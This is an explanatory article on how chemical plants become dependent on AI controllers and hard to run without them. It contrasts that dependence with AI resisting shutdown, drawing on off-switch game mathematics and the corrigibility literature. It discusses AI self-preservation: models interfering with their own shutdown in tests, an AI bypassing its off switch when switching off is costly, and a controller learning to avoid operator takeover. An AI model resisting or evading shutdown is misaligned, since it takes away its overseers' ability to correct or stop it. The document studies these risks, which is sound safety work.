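# How industrial plants become dependent on an AI controller and hard to run without it

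## What exactly is switched off when a plant's AI controller is switched off?

A process plant turns raw materials into products such as fuel, rubber or clean water by heating, mixing, reacting and separating them, usually day and night. Automatic controllers have done most of the minute-by-minute work for decades. In recent years some plants have added an AI controller, a control system that learned its behaviour from data or a simulator instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Once a plant's operations have adapted to such a system, it becomes the incumbent AI controller. Even if nothing in the controller tends to keep it running, the plant and the people who run it can make it hard to remove.

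Switching off a plant's AI controller can mean at least three different things, and each leaves a different person or system in control of the valves.

One example is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. The rubber requires butadiene, which the plant separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. A distillation column is a tall vessel with a boiler at the bottom (the reboiler) and a condenser at the top. Substances that boil easily rise as vapour and leave at the top, and the rest leaves at the bottom. In January 2022, an AI controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa began operating two valves on one of these columns and ran them for 35 days without a manual takeover, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. After the controller had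 run for almost another year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would officially adopt it, and it is still in place.

### The layers of control

The bottom layer consists of the sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and the valves and pumps that change them. *Example regulatory control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five flows that can be adjusted in a distillation column: the liquid returned to the top (the reflux), the vapour boiled up from the bottom, the two product streams, and the vapour condensed overhead.

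Simple feedback loops come next. A loop compares one measurement with its set-point, the value it is supposed to hold, and moves one valve according to the error e between the two. The usual recipe is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative:

valve signal = a·e + b·∫e dt + c·de/dt

The a term responds to the present error. The b term responds to the accumulated error, so even a small lasting offset eventually moves the valve, and the c term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune a, b and c, and the loop then runs unattended. On a column, the obvious loops hold the pressure and the liquid levels in the condenser and reboiler steady. Skogestad adds that the temperature profile needs stabilising too, or the column remains very sensitive to disturbances. His paper *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (2006) recommends a standard arrangement for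 most columns, which combines level loops with a fast temperature loop. Such loops generally run in the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of control computers whose screens the operators watch.

A PID loop controls one variable at a time, which is awkward on a column because more reflux changes the product at both ends. Model predictive control (MPC) handles several variables together. It uses the latest measurements and a mathematical model to predict where the process will go, then searches for the series of valve moves that keeps the predicted values closest to their set-points without crossing an operating limit. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Plant staff often use the broader name advanced process control (APC). Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*,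 describe MPC as the supervisor of the simple loops, which act within seconds. They place an economic optimiser above MPC to work out new set-points every few hours or days from prices and production plans.

An AI controller has no fixed place in this stack. Himmel and colleagues point out that machine learning can support or replace parts of any layer. At Yokkaichi, the AI controller moves valves directly. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tried a different arrangement on a simulated column. Every five minutes, a large language model proposes purity targets for the two products, and conventional control does the rest, including moving the valves. In one version, a checking program also runs a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets. If the copy breaks any of nine constraints, the program blocks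 the proposal and the last acceptable targets stay in force.

Rosenthal's arrangement is still an experiment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes language models as typical of a company's business systems and predictive models as more usual in the plant itself. But the difference between setting targets and moving valves matters a good deal, because an AI controller that only sets targets has a working controller underneath it, while one that moves valves may not.

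The operators supervise all of this from the control room. They respond to alarms and change set-points, and they can put a loop in manual and position the valve themselves.

The safety instrumented system is separate from the control stack and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, regardless of who or what was in control. The Yokkaichi plant kept its alarms, interlocks (automatic blocks and trips) and other safety systems active when it introduced the AI controller, and it also put rule-based limits on the controller. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a conference covered by Control Global. A safety instrumented system can't replace a controller, because it can shut down a column but can't run it to make butadiene.

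### Three ways to switch it off

The most drastic option is plant shutdown, which stops the physical process itself. The AI controller is then out of action only because it has nothing left to control. On the column, shutdown means cutting off the heat and the feed in the right order and leaving the vessel in a safe state. This requires a shutdown procedure or a safety system that can carry one out. A minute after the shutdown starts, the column is still hot and full of hydrocarbons, and either the safety system or an operator with a checklist is in charge.

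According to *No Boots on Deck?* in the trade magazine POWER, the pumps, compressors and subsurface drives on an offshore oil field have to stop and restart in a precise sequence, and a single mistake can lose as much as a week of production.

The alternative is withdrawal, which means taking the AI controller out while the plant is meant to keep running. Something else then has to control the process, and if it is simpler conventional automation, the plant is under fallback control. In Rosenthal's column, for example, if the language model is removed, the MPC beneath it can go on holding the last targets. Since new targets arrive only every five minutes, the column might behave no differently a minute later.

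This works only if the fallback suits the plant's current operating conditions. Rosenthal also tested plain PID control tuned for the column's normal operating point, and that tuning does not carry over to feed rates 20% higher or lower. A plant could therefore have a working fallback controller on its screens that would perform badly when it was needed.

Switching to fallback control can also improve a plant's performance. Rosenthal compared the language model with MPC alone by adding up how far the product purities strayed from target and for how long. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the total error with the language model was roughly a third of the error with MPC alone. When the column only had to withstand disturbances, the language model's error was about ten times larger, so switching it off would have improved control. These results come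 from one simulated column, in a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the exact ratios apply to one language model. They are still a reason not to assume that the most advanced layer is always worth keeping.

A hand-back is a withdrawal after which people run the process by hand. The Yokkaichi column shows how easily it can be mistaken for a return to fallback control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that they had tried and failed to automate two valves with the DCS and APC. Before the AI controller came, operators adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yet the same staff say they had no worries about the AI controller because, if things go wrong, they can "stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", which sounds like one machine taking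 over from another.

When the AI controller stops, the DCS keeps running its usual loops elsewhere on the column, but normal DCS operation presumably means that an operator controls those two valves by hand. That operator needs to be on shift, have time for the job, and remember how each valve affects the level. The plant would also use more steam. ENEOS reports that the AI controller cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, so if manual control is as good as it used to be, steam use would rise by about two thirds, from 60 units to 100.

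The CISA guidance calls for failsafe mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual". Traditional automation needs working equipment with suitable tuning, whereas manual control needs people who are present and have recent practice running the plant by hand.

### Shutdown-hardness and dependence

How difficult or costly it is in practice to end an AI system's operation, whatever the cause, is its shutdown-hardness. Oliver Sourbut's word for it is "un-unpluggability". He had been invited to the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and officials there asked him whether, if it got too dangerous, "can we just unplug it?" He wrote up his answer in *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), which names six properties that make a system harder to unplug:

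- Rapidity: the system gains power or influence too fast for anyone to react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its growing power, or its harmful ends, until too late.
- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so the act of unplugging is itself a challenge.
- Dependence: people benefit from its continued operation, whatever harm it does, and removing it would damage other things they value.
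- Defence: it can act against those who try to unplug it, or deter them from trying.
- Expansionism: it replicates, spreads or grows, which often brings the other properties with it.

Each comes in degrees, and enough of any one can make a system very hard to unplug. Sourbut concentrates on these mechanics and calls motives and incentives "really a separate question". His subject is therefore distinct from incentive-driven resistance, in which an AI can better achieve its objective by preventing its own shutdown.

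Dependence is the property that matters most for an ordinary industrial controller. It is shutdown-hardness that comes from a high withdrawal cost and requires no motive in the AI. The withdrawal cost is everything that a withdrawal loses or puts at risk: output, quality, equipment, safety and service to customers. Sourbut compares dependence to the position of a bank that is "too big to fail", and also cites energy production, telecoms and particular industrial processes. He offers these as analogies, without measurements. They concern society's dependence on the plant, and the plant's dependence on its controller adds another link. For example, customers depend on rubber made from butadiene, and butadiene production may come to depend on one piece of software.

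Some rough arithmetic shows how dependence makes a plant less able to act on doubts about its controller. Suppose that staff suspect a fault. They estimate the probability of a fault at p, the harm if a faulty controller stays in charge at H, and the cost of withdrawing it at W. Leaving aside everything else, they should withdraw the controller when p·H is greater than W, or equivalently when p is greater than W/H. If the harm would be $10 million and withdrawal costs $10,000, any probability above one in a thousand justifies withdrawal. If withdrawal costs $1 million, the probability must be above one in ten, even if the controller is exactly the same.

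The burden of switching a controller off and the harm from leaving it on usually fall on several parties, but this arithmetic assumes only one. Sourbut asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system, since whatever would suffer from its removal is valuable to someone, who then has some incentive to resist. When a chemical plant runs without its controller, the company pays for the extra steam, the shift team does the extra work, and customers wait for late deliveries. The people next door may bear much of the harm if a bad controller stays on, so these groups may disagree about when to withdraw it. Sourbut notes that agreement is difficult even where the danger is relatively clear, as with climate change, and he expects it to be harder for more ambiguous risks. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off AI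 in data centres because it brings them revenue.

Even within one control room, it can be unclear who may switch the controller off. According to Yokogawa, operators phoned a member of staff several times during the 35-day run at Yokkaichi to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a way to stop it but were evidently unsure whether the decision was theirs. The run went well, and the staff say the operators are now comfortable with the controller.

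When an AI controller is new, switching it off loses the plant roughly what the controller had gained. The operators return to last month's way of working, and the steam bill goes back up. Dependence becomes serious when the plant can no longer return to its old way of working, which can happen in three ways. The plant may reduce its back-off, the distance between set-point and operating limit that absorbs fluctuations, until people cannot hold the process by hand. Operators who no longer adjust the valves may fall out of practice. The company may also stop updating its instructions for manual running, or stop rostering enough people to carry them out, so an operator who still remembers how to run the column may be alone on the night shift with an out-of-date manual.

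## How does dependence differ from an AI that resists being switched off?

The better-known worry about switching off AI is incentive-driven resistance, in which the AI acts to prevent its own shutdown. A plant could face resistance, dependence, or both, and a company that mistakes one for the other will spend money on the wrong safeguard.

### The argument that an AI would resist

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is self-protection. In his example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he noted that very smart people still dispute this argument.

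Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one such aim. An agent can have a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can do more for its goal if it still exists later. Bostrom dislikes calling this a "drive", since nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so helps people with most of what they want. He also notes that software that can copy itself has no special reason to protect a particular machine.

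Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. The AI has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. The goal extends into the future, so the AI can do more for it by still running later.
3. The AI can foresee that people may switch it off, and at least one action open to it would make that less likely.
4. Nothing else the AI values outweighs the gain from taking that action.
5. So the AI is likely to take it.

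Omohundro's and Bostrom's accounts rely mostly on the first two premises, but the conclusion needs all four. An ordinary plant controller does not satisfy the third. The Yokkaichi controller controls only two valves, neither of which is connected to its off switch. It could affect its own future only indirectly, for instance by moving the valves so oddly that an operator takes over. A controller trained in a simulator with no operators and no off switch has also had no chance to learn that either exists. An AI agent that can read staff messages and run commands on the plant's computers would satisfy the premise more easily.

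Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent that doesn't resist being switched off "corrigible". Under their four conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes. Soares and colleagues then looked for a way to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best they could do was make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

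### What the argument leaves unproved

Critics have focused on the fourth premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals. Staying on might help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting what the AI will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight each carries, and the general argument includes neither.

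Thorstad's second objection is that human extinction, or something comparably bad, would wreck most goals that an AI might have. Writers use the argument to claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. They would therefore have to show that the AI cares nothing for human welfare, or that some other goal outweighs the catastrophe. Thorstad regards both as strong premises that still need a defence.

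Only the first of these objections carries over to a chemical plant. An explosion would stop production, so a controller built to maximise output has a reason to avoid one. Slow corrosion or a steady leak might not reduce output within the period over which the controller maximises it. The controller can then meet its goal while the harm continues, and this concern doesn't depend on an existential catastrophe.

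In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis, asking what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, another towards keeping one's present desires. These biases hold across a population of possible agents, so they don't settle what a particular machine with known training will do.

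Elliott Thornley (2024) gives a formal version of the argument. He considers an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. From six assumptions, he proves that an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but would rather drop it once told to. Likewise, a request to shut down changes an agent's situation. The request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between ignoring a request and never having received one.

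Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) start from a different assumption, that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each one that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour carrying on, so they conclude that the agent is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption. He says that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered an albino snake.

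Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Thorstad accepts this but argues that the tests are too few and too narrow to show that future systems would do the same when a catastrophe was at stake.

### The off-switch game

The reply about the dog has a mathematical counterpart, and it is the clearest way to see what corrigibility achieves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows its value and the robot doesn't, although the robot's only aim is to do well by the human. The robot moves first and has three options:

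- Act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. By waiting, the robot therefore secures the larger of U and 0 in every case. Its incentive to wait, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the average payoff from waiting minus the better of the two alternatives:

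Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Suppose it thinks U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Acting at once yields 0 on average, and so does switching itself off. If it waits, the human allows the good half of the cases, which are worth 5 on average, and blocks the rest, which then yield 0. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

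The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliably the human decides. A robot that is certain of what the human wants learns nothing from the human's decision, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Even for an uncertain robot, human error can outweigh the benefit of waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be unsafe to let the toddler switch the car off. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them.

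A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also sets the payoff for switching off to 0. This convention is harmless if all that matters is whether the robot's action is better or worse than no action. But once a plant depends on its controller, switching the controller off is no longer equivalent to taking no action.

### A switch that costs something to press

The following extension is this reference's own illustration. Leave the game as it is, except that switching off now pays −C, where C is the withdrawal cost. A rational human will press the switch only if U is less than −C. With U again equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the results are:

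| Withdrawal cost C | Human switches off | Action is harmful, but human leaves the AI on | Average gain from having the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of cases | 0% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 20% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The AI is fully corrigible in every row. It proposes its action, waits, and does what the human decides. Yet when C is 6, the human correctly leaves it running in three fifths of the cases where it is doing harm. For example, if U is −4, switching it off would increase the loss from 4 to 6.

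The switch's value, shown in the last column, is (10 − C)²/40, which falls faster than C rises. A withdrawal cost of 6 is 60% of the way to the level that makes the switch useless, but it already removes 84% of the switch's value. As C rises, the switch remains worth using longest against the worst outcomes, where it is most valuable, but there are few such cases.

The same formula shows how a company can reach a high C through decisions that look reasonable. Suppose a plant makes six small cuts, such as removing a post from the night shift, and each saves 0.3 in the same units and raises C by 1. The first cut reduces the value of the switch by 0.475, which is more than it saves. The next three also lose more than they save, but by a smaller amount each time. The fifth reduces the switch's value by only 0.275 and the sixth by 0.225, because the switch is already worth little by then. A manager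 who arrives after the fourth cut is therefore right to make the next two. In total, the plant saves 1.8 but loses 2.1 in the value of the switch. The savings appear in the accounts every month, but nobody records the lost value because the switch has never been used.

So it can be sensible on the day for staff to refuse to switch off the controller, even though the choices that made this sensible were mistakes. An inquiry that looks only at that day will find that everyone acted reasonably. To find the error, it would have to examine the earlier decision about the night-shift post.

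*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national-security policy on AI, describes the same process across a whole economy. Firms that decline to use AI fall behind those that do. Once AI sets the pace, firms need more of it to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. The cost of pressing the off switch "grows more and more prohibitive", as with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without the AI seizing power. The paper presents this as a scenario and offers no measurements. A single plant is a better place to look for measurements because it has a steam bill, a staff roster and a record of every time an operator took over.

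The numbers in the illustration are arbitrary. The game also assumes that the human knows U exactly, but plant staff usually only suspect that something is wrong. The W/H threshold from the previous section therefore applies as well, with C in place of W.

Human error matters more when C is high. Suppose the human sometimes picks the worse of the two options by mistake. When C is 0, an AI that cares only about the human's interests does best to wait as long as the human is right more than half the time. When C is 6, wrongly pressing the switch does so much harm that the human has to be right about 94% of the time. Below that, the AI serves the human better on average by bypassing the switch. An AI that reasoned this way could start to resist because the plant had become dependent on it, even if it had no stake of its own in staying on. Nothing suggests that a controller adjusting two valves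 reasons about its operators at all, but a low withdrawal cost may help to keep a more capable system corrigible.

### Two causes, two sets of remedies

| | Incentive-driven resistance | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Staying on serves the AI's objective | Withdrawal costs more than people are willing to pay |
| Warning signs | The AI behaves differently when shutdown is in prospect, or interferes with safeguards | Withdrawals become rarer and shorter; back-off shrinks; fewer operators have run the process by hand |
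| Test | Give the AI a chance to obstruct its own shutdown and see whether it does | Withdraw the AI, on the plant or a simulator, and measure what is lost |
| Remedy | A corrigible design, and an off switch beyond the AI's reach | Fallback control, practised operators, wider back-off |

A company can test whether a controller resists being switched off without learning whether the plant depends on it. Suppose a controller has stopped promptly every time anyone pressed the stop button. That is good evidence against resistance, at least under the conditions in which people pressed the button. But if all those stops took place during scheduled maintenance, with the column already shut down, they give no evidence about whether the plant can run without the controller.

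Corrigibility doesn't cure dependence because it changes only what the AI does. After a perfectly obedient controller stops, an operator still has to find the right position for two valves. One of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility is that the agent preserves its programmers' ability to shut it down. Read broadly, this would require a controller to avoid becoming hard to remove, perhaps by not running the plant so close to a limit that no operator could take over. That would be demanding, because the controller would have to estimate how well the night shift could cope and sometimes give up output based on that estimate. Thorstad sets the condition aside and deals only with agents that shut down on request and don't try to stop anyone from making the request.

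Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes a failsafe in which an AI's main goal is to be off. The AI sits inside two nested software enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any dangerously capable AI could break out, reach the button and stop itself. A less capable AI can't get out, so it pursues a secondary goal of being helpful. This AI does the opposite of resisting shutdown, but Conitzer is still concerned about dependence. The AI might fail to escape for years while people come to rely on it extremely, "possibly even existentially", and then find a way out and shut itself down.

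Conitzer thinks people could then return to earlier, slightly less capable AIs if the damage from the shutdown were not too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had made the escape possible, the older AIs might be able to shut down too, which would make them much less useful as backups. He suggests using escape puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that any shutdown would come before people had begun to rely on the AI.

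He also points out that a corrigible AI, one that allows shutdown when humans want it, is safe only if people can judge when to shut it down and then act on that judgment. They may instead "be tempted to continue reaping the benefits". When the withdrawal cost is high, people may leave the AI on because they have calculated correctly rather than out of weakness, as the human does at U = −4 in the illustration above.

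Manual-operation drills have the opposite limitation. The controller resumes after a planned period, so an AI pursuing a goal over months would lose little by stepping aside for an afternoon, and might lose a great deal by obstructing the drill and alarming its owners. Compliance in a drill is therefore weak evidence that the AI would accept permanent removal. Conitzer warns more generally that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but doesn't do so outside the conditions people evaluated. A drill would still expose clumsy interference and show whether the stop button works. It also lowers C, which makes people more willing to use the button.

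Each remedy has its own drawback. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral about how long they keep running, using small puzzles in which an agent collects coins on a grid. The agents learned this well, but Thorstad objects that such an agent will often pass up a button that postpones its shutdown, even when the extra time would let it collect many more coins. He calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and argues that people should be sure of the diagnosis before accepting it. This applies to plants too. If a company's real problem is dependence, accepting a less effective controller for the sake of corrigibility reduces performance and leaves the plant just as hard to run without the controller. Drills and spare operators cost money, which would be equally poorly spent if the problem were a system that had learned to obstruct its removal.

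*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers both kinds of problem in one account of what it takes to intervene. It lists six factors: whether people can locate the process causing trouble, whether they can observe what it does, whether someone has effective authority to act, whether the relevant parts can be isolated, how much important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback capacity exists. The paper gives no scale for these factors and no rule for combining them, so the list can be used as a set of questions but not to calculate a score.

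They are more hopeful about dependence than Hendrycks and colleagues are. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They say this outcome is not inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures can all make interruptions less disruptive. They think the test is whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of their formal right to withdraw it.

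### Whose incentive?

It is tempting to describe dependence as shutdown-hardness without any incentive. That is accurate about the AI and wrong about nearly everyone around it.

Owners have the clearest incentive. The steam saved at Yokkaichi is a reason both to keep the controller on and to adapt the plant around it. Competition strengthens that incentive. If a rival runs closer to its plant's limits and sells more cheaply, a company that keeps a wide back-off from those limits so that its operators can run the plant without the controller is paying for an ability its customers don't see.

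Vendors also gain from dependence because a customer who can't easily remove a product will probably renew the contract. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut saw an incentive for developers to build systems that people depend on, at least while competing for market share. He also expected dependence to create the first practical obstacles to unplugging AI, before the more dramatic properties on his list did. A vendor may increase dependence without intending any harm, for example by putting its engineers to work on a feature that raises output and leaving the fallback mode as it was five years ago.

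Suppose the controller's designers reward it for output. If it can produce more by running closer to an operating limit, it will do so, and operators will find the process harder to control by hand. This raises the withdrawal cost, C, and deepens the plant's dependence, but only as a side effect. The controller's objective contains no term for C, so C can rise or fall depending on what increases output.

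Engineers could use a simulator to test whether a controller makes operator takeover difficult as a side effect or as an aim. They would build two versions of the same column with identical limits, prices and rewards, differing only in how easily an operator can take over, and give the controller information about which version it is in. If it makes the same moves in both, the difficulty of taking over is not influencing them. If it runs closer to the limit only where doing so would keep operators out, and gains no extra output from it, the engineers have found incentive-driven resistance.

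If the controller keeps learning on the real plant, the side effect could become something closer to an aim. When operators take over whenever the controller does something unusual, and each takeover cuts short its reward, the controller may learn to avoid whatever prompts them to step in. This would often make operation smoother, but the controller might also learn to keep a reading just below the level at which people start to worry. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied a technical remedy. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong treat each interruption as a forced change in the agent's behaviour, and certain learning methods then arrive at the same policy as they would without interruptions, provided these are not too frequent. The remedy would keep takeovers from teaching the controller to avoid them, but it would not change how much the plant depends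 on the controller.

Dependence can increase across an industry without any person or machine wanting it to. Suppose companies try many controllers over the years and drop those that disappoint. They drop a disappointing controller quickly if it is cheap to remove, but give it another year to improve if removal is expensive. After a decade, a disproportionate number of the controllers still in service will be expensive to remove, even if no buyer or designer intended this.

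## Which plants already run under AI control, and what could they fall back on?

Few AI controllers have been in service long enough for this kind of sifting to have begun. At the end of 2026, there are only a handful of well-documented cases of an AI controller moving the valves of a full-scale process unit. Most are in Japan, and the oldest took control in January 2022. Many more products advise operators, who make the adjustments themselves. Nearly all the information about both groups, including the reported savings, comes from the companies that make or use the systems.

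### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The controller on the ENEOS Materials column is FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. It tries valve moves, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually learns a rule for choosing moves that bring higher rewards. Engineers decide what to reward, and on this column they had to balance a steady liquid level and pure butadiene against saving steam.

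Trial and error is too dangerous on a vessel full of hydrocarbons, so engineers trained FKDPP on a simulator, which they built from the column's design information. According to Yokogawa (2022), the project began in August 2020 with a Japanese government subsidy, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The engineers checked the trained controller against past operating records, including how it behaved when something had gone wrong, and then against live data.

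For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. If engineers found a move hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training the controller, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said in a talk covered by Control Global. The checks also covered whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. After these checks, FKDPP moved the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and all the butadiene produced met its specification.

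The veterans could judge FKDPP because they had set the valves themselves. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they are building a successor, and the people who review it may have spent years watching FKDPP instead of setting the valves. The staff think operators can learn from the controller's unexpected moves. But an operator who learned about the column this way would judge the new AI partly by how FKDPP behaved.

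FKDPP resumed control of the column after a maintenance shutdown. When the companies announced its adoption in March 2023, they reported that it had kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. The 40% saving in steam applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement. The announcement doesn't give the tonnage, so an outsider can't work out what a month of manual control would cost.

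Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the controller coped with changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. According to the later case study, a new and more stable version replaced it after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. These may be two different shutdowns. But if plant modifications sometimes require a new model, operators need another way to run the column when that model is late or performs poorly.

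Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. That doesn't rule out other problems, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection, that could have forced operators to take over. He didn't say how many times operators had taken over since the first 35 days.

Conventional automation never managed these two valves, so the natural fallback is still operators' skill at controlling them by hand. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa mentions prepared responses to a malfunction and an established system for dealing with one, but doesn't describe either. It lists a safety benefit: highly experienced operators no longer need to control the column by hand around the clock. Neither company says in its published accounts whether operators still practise manual control.

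The Yokkaichi controller saves operators little work. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of plant-safety projects that Japan's industry ministry funded, gives an expected saving of about 70 person-days a year. Operators used to make an adjustment every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 a year. Seventy eight-hour days contain 33,600 minutes, so each adjustment took about a minute. Staffing one post around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, and the expected saving is only about 6% of those shifts.

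ENEOS Materials could therefore hardly have cut a job because of this controller alone. Returning control to the operators should not require an extra person, but someone would have to be able to decide within about a minute, at any hour of the night, where to set two valves. The operator would also have to work differently from the controller, because the staff say that a person can't operate both valves at the same time, as FKDPP can.

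FKDPP keeps the liquid level in the column within 5% of its target, and they would like to narrow this to about 2%. A steadier level doesn't reduce the back-off by itself, but it allows the company to run closer to a limit. They also say they can go straight back to the current model if the new one doesn't work. That is a sensible precaution against a bad update, but it wouldn't help if the fault lay in something both models share, such as a sensor or the computer they run on.

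### Whole units at Kawasaki and Fadhili

The ENEOS group has handed more of the process to AI at its Kawasaki refinery, using a system it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Process Worldwide's *Autonomous Plant Operations is Now Possible with Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-day trial of the system. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that, after the trial, the system began running a butadiene extraction unit continuously in January 2023.

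A year later, the AI system took over an atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions for further processing. It tracks 24 key variables there and adjusts 13 valves at once (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024). ENEOS (2024) also reports stable control while the unit switches from one crude oil to another. This is a much harder test than steady operation because the feed to the whole unit changes.

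The Kawasaki crude unit is a more worrying candidate for dependence than the column at Yokkaichi because it has more valves to hand back and other parts of the refinery need what it produces. But people have run it before. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* claims that the system is more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation. It also reports that there are 930 sensors to monitor and that the work requires a high level of skill and experience. It doesn't explain what happens when the AI stops, or how much of the work conventional loops could take over.

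ENEOS says its goal is plant operation "independent of human skills", as experienced operators become scarce. According to the ministry's casebook, the company's plans for the freed staff include more equipment inspections, which could prevent breakdowns. ENEOS also hopes that AI could eventually keep plants running with a small crew during an epidemic. That would give a plant a fallback when staff are unavailable, but if the company then made the small crew permanent, the plant would no longer have enough people to run it without the AI.

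The shortage of operators makes it harder to show that AI causes dependence. According to METI, 44% of employees at Japanese plant companies were aged 45 or over, with retirements due from 2030, so these plants would lose some manual skill even without an AI controller. If no one at a refinery can run its crude unit by hand in 2035, the reason may be that the controller displaced the skill or that the skilled operators retired. The cause affects the remedy, because removing the controller wouldn't bring back people who have retired.

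The largest known deployment of FKDPP is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents, which are separately trained controllers and not chatbots, now control this process directly.

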